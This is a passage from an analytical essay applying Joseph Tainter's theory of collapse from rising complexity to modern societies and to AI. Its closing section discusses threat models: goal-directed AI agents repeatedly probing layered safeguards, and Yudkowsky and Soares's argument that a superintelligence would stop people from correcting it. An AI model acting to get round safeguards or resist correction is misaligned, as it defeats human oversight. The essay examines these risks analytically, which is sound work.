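Tainter is reluctant to say that modern society is about to collapse. When McKenzie pointed to inflation and discontent, which Tainter lists among the symptoms of decline, Tainter replied that some people are always discontented. He called recessions and Covid "minor" crises by historical standards and expects people to muddle through. Gilbert's *Fragile & Impermanent*, an article from Tainter's university, discusses the limits of historical comparison more. Connected countries can rescue a neighbour in trouble, but they could also all collapse together.

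He is cautious about forecasting, but he has no doubt that the theory itself applies. He said on The Great Simplification that he had realised while writing the book that it applied "to us today". He also said that high oil prices had seriously worried him in 2008, and that industrial societies would probably have collapsed without the new oil from fracking. He offered no calculation to support this remarkable claim. The example also shows how a new source of energy can upset a prediction made from the curve, which is a good reason for his reluctance to forecast.

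### Whether the theory could be wrong

Critics suspect that Tainter's theory explains collapses only after they have happened. Roman makes the same complaint about most other theories. Societies usually survived many invasions, droughts and revolts before the one that destroyed them, so a historian who blames the last one is choosing evidence to fit the theory. Roman prefers Tainter's account because it explains how a society became fragile enough to be destroyed by a kind of shock it had survived before.

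But Roman also rejects class conflict as an explanation because every society has it, and the same objection could also apply to diminishing returns, which Tainter thinks every society has. A society close to collapse should be further along the curve of diminishing returns than others, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that in advance.

Tainter argued in 1988 that a single country could no longer collapse, because rivals would absorb it, so any future collapse would be global. *Your Book Review* points out that the Soviet Union fell apart almost immediately afterwards. A defender could reasonably answer that its successor states kept their schools, tax offices and armies, so most of the complexity survived. Whether the prediction failed therefore depends on how one defines collapse.

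Timing raises a similar difficulty. Tainter's definition requires a collapse to take no more than a few decades, but John Michael Greer objects in *How Civilizations Fall* that many of Tainter's examples took far longer. Rome's troubles lasted for centuries. The definition can still fit Rome if only the final disintegration of the western provinces counts as the collapse and everything earlier counts as the approach to it.

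The word "problem" can be defined even more loosely. During the worst years of the third century, emperors had many portrait busts made, invented heroic deeds for themselves and gave the people of Rome more free food. These measures solved a problem for an emperor who feared being murdered but did nothing for a farmer in Gaul. If anything a powerful person wants counts as a problem, then all complexity solves problems and no evidence could show otherwise.

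Tainter partly answers this by saying that, whether rulers serve the public or exploit it, one still has to ask what people get for their investment in complexity. A tyrant also has to pay soldiers and placate crowds, and these costs can rise faster than the results. This defends his claim that returns fall but not his claim about why complexity grows, and a critic can accept either claim without the other.

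A more practical difficulty is measuring complexity. When American forces landed in North Africa in 1942, they brought 500,000 kinds of item but had loaded the ships haphazardly, so they had to unload nearly everything to find anything. Tainter calls this complicated but not complex, because the cargo wasn't organised. Variety is much easier to measure than organisation, and archaeologists often have no evidence of either.

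Measurement of social complexity has improved since 1988. Peter Turchin, who tests theories of history statistically, and his colleagues (2018) scored 414 past societies on nine features such as population, levels of hierarchy and writing. The features rose and fell together so closely that a single scale captured about three quarters of the variation. Researchers can therefore compare roughly how complex societies were. However, Tainter's explanation of collapse depends on what the inhabitants gained from complexity, which the scale does not measure.

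### Offices that grow by themselves

Perhaps some offices solve no problem. The British naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked in the 1950s that work expands to fill the time available. In his example, an official who feels overworked asks for two subordinates rather than share his job with a colleague who might become a rival. The subordinates write memoranda that he has to correct, and soon all three are busy.

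Parkinson supported the joke with figures, which Tainter reprints. Between 1914 and 1967 the number of ships in the Royal Navy fell from 542 to 114 and its officers and men from 125,000 to 83,900. Over the same period the number of officials and clerks at the Admiralty, which ran the navy, rose from 4,366 to 33,574. (Tainter calls this an increase of 769%, but it is 669%.) The Colonial Office grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, while the empire it administered was shrinking.

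Tainter accepts the figures but not the explanation. Private companies in Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States also came to employ more administrators for each production worker, though competition should have discouraged them from hiring people they didn't need. He concludes that larger and more specialised organisations need more administrators because they have more information to process and more parts to coordinate. This argument is persuasive about industry in general but less so about the Colonial Office, which had no competitors. It may better explain the Admiralty's growth, since a ship of 1967 carried radar and missiles and took far more planning than one of 1914.

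Organisations also create work for one another without anyone wanting a larger staff. *Your Book Review* gives an example from Indiana during the Covid vaccinations. The state listed the available appointments at each site separately, so a resident wrote a program that collected them on one page. The state noticed the extra load on its website and blocked the program. Although both wanted people to get vaccinated, each spent effort getting round the other.

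In *Is an increasing complexity a result of inevitable processes*, the Swedish farmer and writer Gunnar Rundgren is not convinced that complexity comes mainly from efforts to solve real problems. He agrees that modern societies use much of their growth to keep themselves running. But he thinks many societies lived for long periods without continual growth, through cycles of progress and decline. He also doubts that complexity and energy use can or should keep increasing, and he links complexity to inequality, whether markets or officials are in charge.

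The essay gives little evidence of how much complexity is useless. That share would be very hard to estimate, because a safety rule that prevents disasters looks useless in years without one. Rundgren's point about long periods without growth is harder for Tainter to answer. If new problems arise everywhere and people usually respond by adding complexity, Tainter needs to explain why some societies stayed roughly the same for centuries. He allows that foragers could move away from trouble, but many of these societies farmed and had nowhere to go.

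### War and extraction

Turchin and colleagues later tested the main theories against one another in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used Seshat, a database in which historians and archaeologists record standard facts about several hundred past societies, century by century. They measured complexity by a society's size, its levels of hierarchy and how specialised its government was, then tried to predict each measure from earlier conditions in the same society. They allowed for the influence of neighbours and shared cultural ancestry, so that societies that had copied one another would not count as independent cases.

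Researchers tested 17 possible causes, including some drawn from theories about public goods, class conflict and warfare, in more than 100,000 combinations. In the best combination, strong roles went to productive agriculture and new military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC. A plausible explanation is that farming produced the surplus, and mounted raiders forced their neighbours to organise on a larger scale or be conquered.

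This is better evidence than a few well-chosen examples, but the records for early societies are patchy, and a third factor could have caused both the earlier conditions and the later ones they predict. Tainter could also argue that the result supports his theory, because a hostile army is a problem to be solved. He already describes the Maya cities as rivals and says that no state in such a competition dares to withdraw.

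Even so, a town that digs a canal against drought gets more water, while two rival towns that each double their armies end up as safe as before but poorer. Each would be worse off if it alone stopped, so complexity can keep growing after it has stopped benefiting anyone. Tainter's curve describes what a society gains from its own investment, but under competition the gain also depends on what its neighbours have done.

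Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, explains social complexity mainly by domination. *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers more than 400 societies over 5,000 years and calls large hierarchical states Goliaths. He thinks they arose where rulers had a resource they could easily see and seize, such as stored grain, weapons that a few people could monopolise, such as bronze swords, and land hemmed in by desert, sea or mountains, which made it hard for subjects to leave. On this view, a tax office solves a problem for rulers, who want to take grain from unwilling subjects.

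Kemp also explains collapse differently. He argues that as the elite takes more, the poor grow weaker, the rich fight over the wealth, and the state becomes so fragile that a war or an epidemic can bring it down. He notes that people grew taller and healthier after Rome fell. That fits his account, but it would also fit a simpler one, that a smaller population had more land and food per person. Tainter agrees that collapse can be a relief to taxpayers.

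The Roman evidence partly supports each theory, and any one cause alone would leave much of it unexplained. The emperors faced real invasions. Most of the new spending went on soldiers, as we would expect from Turchin's result, and some of those soldiers fought other Romans for the throne. Large landowners generally did well while small farmers lost their land, which fits the pattern Kemp describes.

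### A model society of 400 families

Whatever starts the growth of complexity, one can ask whether growth alone is enough to cause a collapse. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, built a very simple society to find out. It has 400 nodes, each of which stands for something like a family line, with random links between them. All of them begin as labourers, who produce energy. The model then repeats these steps:

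1. It draws a number R between 0 and 1 for how good conditions are. R is usually close to 1 but is occasionally much lower.
2. Labourers without a link to an administrator produce R each. If n labourers have such a link, together they produce R × n^1.05, because coordination makes them more efficient.
3. If total production is less than 1 per node, the society appoints one more administrator, choosing the labourer with the most links.
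4. The new administrator stops producing energy, and the labourers linked to it become coordinated. A second administrator adds nothing for a labourer who already has one.

The first appointments help a lot because well-connected administrators coordinate many labourers. Later appointees mostly reach people who already have an administrator, so the society loses a labourer and gains almost nothing. In the basic version, administrators never become labourers again, and the society collapses when all 400 members are administrators and nobody produces anything.

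Suppose that every remaining labourer already has a link to an administrator. Under the formula, with 30 administrators, the other 370 people produce so much that conditions cause a shortage in only about 4% of steps. This rises to 14% with 60 administrators and 62% with 90. With 100, the remaining 300 labourers produce slightly less than the society needs even in perfect conditions (300^1.05 ≈ 399), so every step brings a shortage and another administrator. This happens without conditions getting any worse, because each administrator added in response to a shortage reduces the society's reserve and makes the next shortage more likely.

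Schunck and colleagues found two ways to make the modelled society last longer. One is for administrators to increase the labourers' efficiency by more. With a large enough increase, the society may last until an exceptionally severe shock. The other is to let nodes switch roles at random. When on average at least one of the 400 nodes switches at each step, the society can last a very long time. But rare switching can make things worse, because at first it mostly turns labourers into administrators. In one run with frequent switching, the society settled at slightly more than half administrators and about half the energy it supposedly needed, and it survived only because the model doesn't include starvation.

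The model shows that Tainter's mechanism is consistent, but it can't show that real societies work this way, because its rules allow only one response to a shortage. Schunck and colleagues defend this restriction by citing Tainter's view that governments rarely simplify voluntarily. They also mention an earlier model by Guzmán and colleagues, in which complex societies with intensive farming stopped collapsing. In that model, the food supply limited the size of the warrior class. The difference between the two models suggests that much depends on whether a society can cut offices it no longer has the resources to maintain.

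### If intelligence becomes cheap

If complexity comes from solving problems, AI could make societies simpler or more complex. AI agents might read every rule that applies to building a house, find that 40 permits require the same information, and replace them with one. But if agents also make each new rule less work to administer, officials will have less reason to avoid adding rules. In the invented example at the start, halving the cost of a unit of complexity from 4 to 2 raises the best level from 8 units to 9. The society is then more complex but also better off, with 81 left over instead of 64. Tainter's theory would then be a warning only if people kept adding complexity past the new best level, as he thinks they usually do.

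Parkinson's officials would want even more subordinates if they could use AI agents. At present, an official has to find money for subordinates' salaries, and the finance ministry can refuse it. If an agent costs almost nothing, the main limit on how many subordinates he can have disappears. The agents might not feel rivalry, but they could still make work for one another by writing reports.

Competition would produce more complexity whether or not the complexity was useful. Suppose one company in a dispute uses AI agents to file 1,000 legal claims where it used to file ten. The other company needs agents to answer them, and the court needs agents to sort through the claims and responses. Neither company can safely stop first. Even if a simpler procedure existed, they would adopt it only if they could agree on it and enforce it, so the outcome would depend on whether AI helps rivals commit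 to agreements.

On Kemp's account, AI would matter most by changing what rulers need from their subjects. Tax collectors can take bribes, soldiers can refuse to fire, and farmers can hide their grain or run away. Obedient AI agents that kept the accounts and watched the borders would remove many of these limits. Rundgren quotes the archaeologist Gary Feinman, who argues that power tends to concentrate when governments get their income from resources they monopolise instead of their own people's labour. A government that drew most of its income from AI systems it controlled would be in that position. It might also have fewer offices and simpler rules than today's governments, since a ruler who doesn't need people's cooperation has less reason to bargain with them. A fall in complexity would therefore be weak evidence that AI was solving people's problems.

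## Whether cheap intelligence changes the returns on complexity

If AI reduces the resources that complexity requires, how far a society should expand depends on how quickly the benefits of adding more run out. In the earlier invented example, halving the resources required raised the best level of complexity only from 8 units to 9, because the total benefit soon peaked. The total benefit might instead keep rising, with each new office or technology solving a smaller problem than the last. AI would then make a much larger difference to the best level.

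### A worked example

Let C be the level of complexity and 10 ln(1 + C) its total benefit, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each unit of complexity takes k to maintain. The next unit always adds 10/(1 + C) to the benefit, so the society does best where this equals k, at C = 10/k − 1. The numbers are again invented, and nobody knows the benefit curve of a real society.

| Situation | Cost per unit (k) | Complexity (C) | Benefit | Total cost | Left over |
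|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 9 | 23.0 | 9 | 14.0 |
| AI halves the cost, society stays as it is | 0.5 | 9 | 23.0 | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| AI halves the cost, society expands | 0.5 | 19 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 20.5 |
| AI fails after the expansion | 1 | 19 | 30.0 | 19 | 11.0 |

The table supports both optimism and pessimism. With AI, the society doubles its complexity for almost the same total cost and has nearly 50% more left over. But if the AI fails and the society can't shed the added complexity, as in the last row, its costs immediately double and it has less left over than before it had AI. It then can't survive a shock costing 12, which it could have survived at the start.

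Most of the gain, 4.5, comes from running the old institutions with fewer resources. Expanding them adds another 1.9 but leaves the society with 11.0 instead of 14.0 if the AI fails. Expansion therefore raises average income only if the chance of failure is below about 39%. A society that worries more about surviving a bad year than about its average income should expand only if the chance is much lower than that.

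The danger in the last row depends on the shape of the benefit curve. With the earlier curve, a society that expanded from 8 units to 9 and then lost its AI would have 63 left instead of 64, a small loss. The danger also depends on Tainter's view that governments rarely give up what they have taken on. If the society in the last row could go back to 9 units, it would have 14.0 again and would have lost nothing by expanding.

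The hopeful rows depend on AI halving the whole cost of a unit. If half of that cost is human checking that AI can't do, k can't fall below 0.5 even if AI does everything else for free. A single halving also brings only a one-time gain. For the society to keep getting richer this way, k has to keep falling, which takes a steady supply of new ideas.

### Ideas that are harder to find

Some of the best modern evidence of falling returns concerns research itself. Deborah Strumsky, José Lobo and Tainter found in 2010 that American patents per inventor had fallen by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005, as teams of inventors grew larger. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The evidence on chips is stronger because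 it measures the effort needed for the same improvement each time, while patents range from new drugs to slightly better lids.

AI has made at least one kind of result far cheaper to find. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, long-standing open problems. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten results would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices.

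In October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts at once, produced by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. OpenAI withdrew the first three manuscripts in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

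Most of the collection has not been fully checked. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. One expert who spent two weeks on each manuscript would need about 30 working years to check them all.

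Computers can do much of this checking. Mint reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and only 17 more on formalising and verifying it. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the mistake is probably not fatal, but people who read the paper were not reading the proof that the computer had checked.

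A correct proof is of little use to other mathematicians if they can't follow it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. The colleague could make so little sense of the paper that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. So AI has made proofs enormously easier to find and a good deal easier to verify, but it has done much less to make them easier to understand.

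It is too early to conclude that AI has reversed the fall in research productivity. Paper counts, like patent counts, are a poor measure of benefit. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model is making progress on hard problems or mostly solving ones that nobody had spent much time on.

### Research that speeds up research

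AI might also help find better ways of building AI, and the improved AI could then do even more research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong this feedback must be to sustain itself in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year. But companies kept hiring more researchers and buying more chips throughout that period, so it is unclear whether progress would keep its pace if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing.

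Suppose that a 10% gain in efficiency makes further improvements arrive 4% faster, because researchers can build on it. Steady percentage growth would require improvements to arrive 10% faster, so growth slows. Bloom's research suggests that industries from farming to semiconductors are in this position. With AI, better methods also produce more capable models that help with the research. If that help makes improvements arrive another 6% faster, growth holds steady, and if it adds more, growth accelerates without extra people or chips.

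To test whether AI has reached this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues measure its capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many tests. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to reach the threshold. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to about 2.4 times the original productivity, compared with about 4 times for a 15% gain.

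That is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but not strong evidence. The 9% relies on engineers' reports of how much AI increases their output, and such reports range from 1.4 to 4 times as much. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists who made the estimate, call it "very loose" in a note for METR. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and the return seems to have been rising.

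AI also can't yet replace some inputs, such as the chips an agent needs to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction of this kind will keep progress closer to linear than explosive, because adding agents also adds repetition and waste.

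Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a more dramatic result with similar mathematics in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They include the rest of the economy, where discoveries in one field help others and higher output finances more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough.

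Both groups keep diminishing returns in their equations and disagree with Tainter only about whether something else can outweigh them. He could accept either model. In a society where research feedback had passed the threshold, each idea would still be harder to find than the last, but there would be so many more researchers, most of them AI systems, that k would keep falling.

### Where the software gains went

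Software is a good place to look for these effects because programmers adopted AI early and record nearly everything they do. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier, before most people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

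| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes offered for others to review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Part of the first drop is probably an illusion, because AI tools may write ten lines where a person would write three. The later drops matter more. Once the code is written, somebody has to read it, decide whether it belongs in the product, combine it with other changes and take responsibility for releasing it.

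Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and this human effort, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. As an illustration, if AI-written code and human effort have equal weight at one stage of production, doubling the code without adding human effort raises that stage's output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

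More of the gain disappeared after release. Many more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share of these apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. AI also doesn't add to the hours people have in a day to use apps.

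These figures describe people who chose to use AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Who is using AI to code?*, from somewhat earlier data, that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. In their data release, they estimated that this raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

One company's records show in more detail what happened to the people doing the checking. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software firm told its engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output was rising across the firm for other reasons too, so He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold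 increase to AI. (Two stricter methods give increases below 20%, which could be chance, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.)

Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the firm handed much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people reviewed less closely, and that the firm couldn't get more careful attention from each of them.

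The share of changes that the firm later had to reverse stayed flat, so by that measure the software did not get worse. This gives some hope that AI can take over the checking too, but counting reversals misses faults that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to change later. Some companies have gone further than this firm. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid people to review code.

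AI also helped less where the firm already had a lot of old code. Developers produced 44% more in repositories created since 2022 but only about 12% more in older ones, and the smaller increase might be due to chance. The newer repositories use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, this is what Tainter would expect if existing complexity makes each addition harder. Meanwhile, the firm's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines in roughly two years.

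The two studies are less favourable than the worked example, where k is the cost of maintaining complexity. In both, AI cut the cost of creating something new by much more than the cost of checking it, and neither measured the cost of maintaining it for ten years. A society in that position would build a great deal and bear much of the cost later.

### Energy

In *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025) apply Tainter's account of complexity and energy to digital technology. They argue that computers let societies organise themselves more efficiently, that societies use the savings to become more complex, and that people then can't give up the computers. They cite an estimate that the digital sector's energy use grows by 9% a year.

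Data centres still use a modest share of the world's energy. The International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that they used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly less than 3%. Electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy people use, so data centres would account for roughly 0.6% of all energy use, and AI for only part of that. The projection could be too low, because it dates from April 2025, before companies announced much of the construction now under way.

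The projection implies growth of about 15% a year. Another ten years at that rate would bring data centres' electricity use to around 3,800 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the whole United States uses today. Power grids come under strain sooner where companies build many data centres close together, because local power lines can reach capacity even when average demand across the country is manageable.

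Electricity for computers is unlikely to make complexity unsustainable in the next few years. AI's indirect effect on energy use could be larger. If AI leads to more products, mines and journeys, the energy they use won't be counted in data centres' electricity use. Hagens's argument that greater efficiency raises total consumption is mainly about this indirect effect, so figures on data centres can't test it.

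Girard and colleagues also describe how few suppliers the system relies on. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs several hundred million dollars. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, leads the production of those chips. A war or an earthquake could therefore make AI scarce even if electricity were plentiful.

### Whether cheaper paperwork means more of it

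AI is already good at filling in forms, but the software engineer Vivek Haldar expects people to spend more time on them, rather than less, as is hoped. In *The Complexity Ratchet*, he argues that each tool for handling complexity leads people to create more of it, and that they can't easily go back. Spreadsheets, for example, made more elaborate finance possible, and accountants stayed in work because somebody had to keep track of it. He also doubts that bills in Congress would run to thousands of pages without word processors.

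If paperwork followed the worked example, people would spend as long on compliance as before but comply with twice as many rules.

Haldar offers no data, and his guess that spreadsheets multiplied the number of accountants by 10 or 100 can't be right. The United States has roughly 1.5 million accountants and auditors. A hundredfold increase would mean it had only 15,000 in 1979, when the first popular spreadsheet went on sale, but it had far more. Haldar is also unsure whether people will do the extra work. They may remain necessary, as accountants did, or their numbers may collapse while output grows, as happened with farmers.

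Road tolls provide better evidence. In *E-ZTax* (2009), the economist Amy Finkelstein studied American toll roads that introduced electronic collection, which lets drivers pay without stopping or finding change. She estimated that tolls eventually became 20 to 40% higher than they would have been without it. Drivers were much less aware of what they paid, and the authorities became less careful about raising tolls near elections. An AI agent that silently completed a family's tax return or a builder's permit application could weaken resistance to new requirements in the same way. Finkelstein studied the level of a charge, though, and did not directly examine the number of rules.

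Evidence on the length of laws is more mixed. In *Complex societies and the growth of the law* (2020), Daniel Martin Katz, Corinna Coupette and two colleagues found that American and German federal legislation had expanded a great deal in about 25 years, which fits Haldar's account. But they attributed this mainly to the growth of the welfare state and of the taxes that support it. Word processors may only have made it easier for legislators to write down the additional things they wanted to do.

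The people who write a rule usually don't bear most of its cost. Suppose the rule-makers in the worked example notice only half the cost of complexity. Before AI, they build 19 units of complexity instead of 9, which leaves the society a net benefit of 11.0. When AI halves the true cost, they build 39 units. The net benefit rises to 17.4, which may be why nobody objects. If the AI then fails, those 39 units cost 39 to maintain but provide a benefit of only 36.9, so the society can no longer support itself.

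This suggests that the outcome depends on whether anyone counts the full burden of a rule before adding it. AI could also help with that, for example by estimating the total hours people would spend filling in a new form. But an official who gains from the rule has little reason to request such an estimate.

### Losing the AI after relying on it

If AI fails, complexity may take more resources to maintain than it did before AI, because people may have forgotten how to do the work. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, assess a model of this by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and adds a little to the profession's knowledge. If an AI system supplies the diagnosis, the patient benefits but the profession learns nothing. Shared knowledge slowly declines, and the AI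 system's advice gets worse because it draws on that knowledge.

The model predicts a collapse of knowledge only if people sharply reduce their own efforts when AI becomes more accurate, and nobody has measured how sharply they do. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar sites. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may have kept doing so in private. Kallel and El Louadi also question the assumption that AI can't add to general knowledge. OpenAI's mathematics makes their objection reasonable, provided that people can learn to read it.

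Suppose that in the worked example, people have lost skills by the time the AI fails, so k rises to 1.5. The society at 19 units then has only about 1.5 left over, compared with 11.0 if people had kept their skills. Paying some people to practise work that AI normally does would look wasteful every year until the AI failed.

Higher prices could leave the society worse off than before it had AI, even if the AI kept working. At 19 units this happens once k rises above about 0.84, so suppliers would only have to take back two thirds of the saving. A single supplier could charge almost enough to bring k back to 1, and the society would pay, because refusing would leave it with 11.0 and all its offices to run by hand. Competition would keep the price down as long as customers could switch suppliers without rebuilding everything they had added.

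## Whether risks from AI differ in kind from those of earlier technologies

A society that loses its AI systems, or has to pay much more for them, is poorer but can recover. Perrow and Collingridge also had recoverable failures in mind, and their advice is useful when people survive the failure. Whether it applies to advanced AI depends on how closely AI resembles the technologies they studied.

People often argue about whether AI's dangers differ in kind or only in degree without saying how they would tell. One way is to check whether the safeguards used for earlier technologies still work. The dangers differ only in degree if people can cope by using more of these safeguards, such as more inspectors, longer tests and faster alarms, and in kind if at least one safeguard stops working however much of it people use.

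In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) find the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology "difficult to sustain". Engineers have long built machines that plan and learn from feedback, and software has always been easy to copy. They are concerned about the combination of abilities in AI systems, which could work in many fields, communicate quickly, use tools, carry out long series of actions and run in many places at once.

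### Six features

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Aviation | The internet | Advanced AI | Kind or degree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit of goals | None | None, though they evolve | Autopilots hold a course that people set | Computer worms repeat fixed steps | Plans and finds ways round obstacles | Kind |
| Room to learn from accidents | Good for accidents, none for all-out war | Good for small leaks, poor for a pandemic | Excellent | Excellent | Good so far, perhaps none with a superintelligence | Degree so far |
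| Speed | About half an hour between continents | Days to months | Seconds, in one aircraft | Minutes, worldwide | Seconds for each step, for days on end | Degree |
| Identical copies failing together | Rare | Near-copies spread together | A fleet can share a fault | Millions of computers can share a fault | Copies can share a fault in judgement | Degree |
| Ease of spread | Needs rare materials | Hard to make, but spreads by itself | Needs factories and trained crews | Very easy | Expensive to train, easy to copy | Degree |
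| Help in improving itself | None | Blind evolution | Little | Helps researchers share work | Does some of the research on its successors | Degree so far |

The clearest difference in kind between AI and earlier technologies is that AI can pursue goals. A stuck valve has no goal, so engineers can protect a plant with several layers of defence. If three independent barriers each fail once in 100 times, a random fault gets through all three once in a million times. An agent whose goal lies behind the barriers can keep trying. If it tries each barrier 100 times, it has a 63% chance of passing any one of them and a 25% chance of passing all three, even if it learns nothing from its failures. It would take about 30 such barriers to bring the chance back to one in a million, and an agent that understood them might find a single way round them all.

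Banks and armies already guard against people who behave like this by limiting what each person can access, watching for odd behaviour and punishing those they catch. The danger is therefore new for a technology, though people have long posed it. Some of these defences also work for AI agents, but the threat of prison does not.

AI developers can still learn from accidents in much the way that aircraft makers do. After two Comet jets broke up in 1954, investigators repeatedly pressurised the cabin of another Comet in a water tank until the metal cracked, and manufacturers everywhere used the result. This kind of learning has been more limited with nuclear weapons. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. Engineers could study what had nearly gone wrong, but nobody can learn by trial and error how to prevent an all-out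 nuclear war.

AI failures are not unusually fast compared with earlier computer failures. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable computers within about ten minutes. But Slammer did the same thing to every machine, so network operators could stop it everywhere in the same way. An AI agent could change its approach while people were still working out what it had done. Automatic shutdowns would help against both, so speed alone looks like a difference of degree.

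Earlier technologies have also had shared faults. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019 because of the same flight-control software, and regulators grounded every plane of that type. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at once. Sienicki and Sienicki worry that institutions relying on the same AI models could also fail together. A regulator could suspend a model, as it grounds an aircraft, if hospitals and power companies had something else to use.

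AI most resembles an engineered pathogen in how easily it spreads. Making a pathogen takes rare skill, but it can then spread with very little effort. A trained model is a file, so a thief who copies it gets the benefit of all the chips and researchers that produced it. Unlike a pathogen, the model still needs computers to run, and governments can track large orders of chips more easily than a file.

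Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so AI that helps with AI research continues an old practice. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. If it became strong enough, AI's risks might differ in kind from those of earlier technologies, because people could no longer count on having time to study the faults of one generation of AI before the next arrived.

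### A failure that allows no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that superintelligence would remove the chance to learn from accidents altogether. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so they can't simply look up what goals a system has acquired.
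2. They can safely study and correct a system only while it is too weak to defeat them.
3. A superintelligence would be strong enough to defeat them, and it would face choices that no weaker system had ever had.
4. If its goals then turned out to be wrong, it would stop people from correcting them, and everyone would die.

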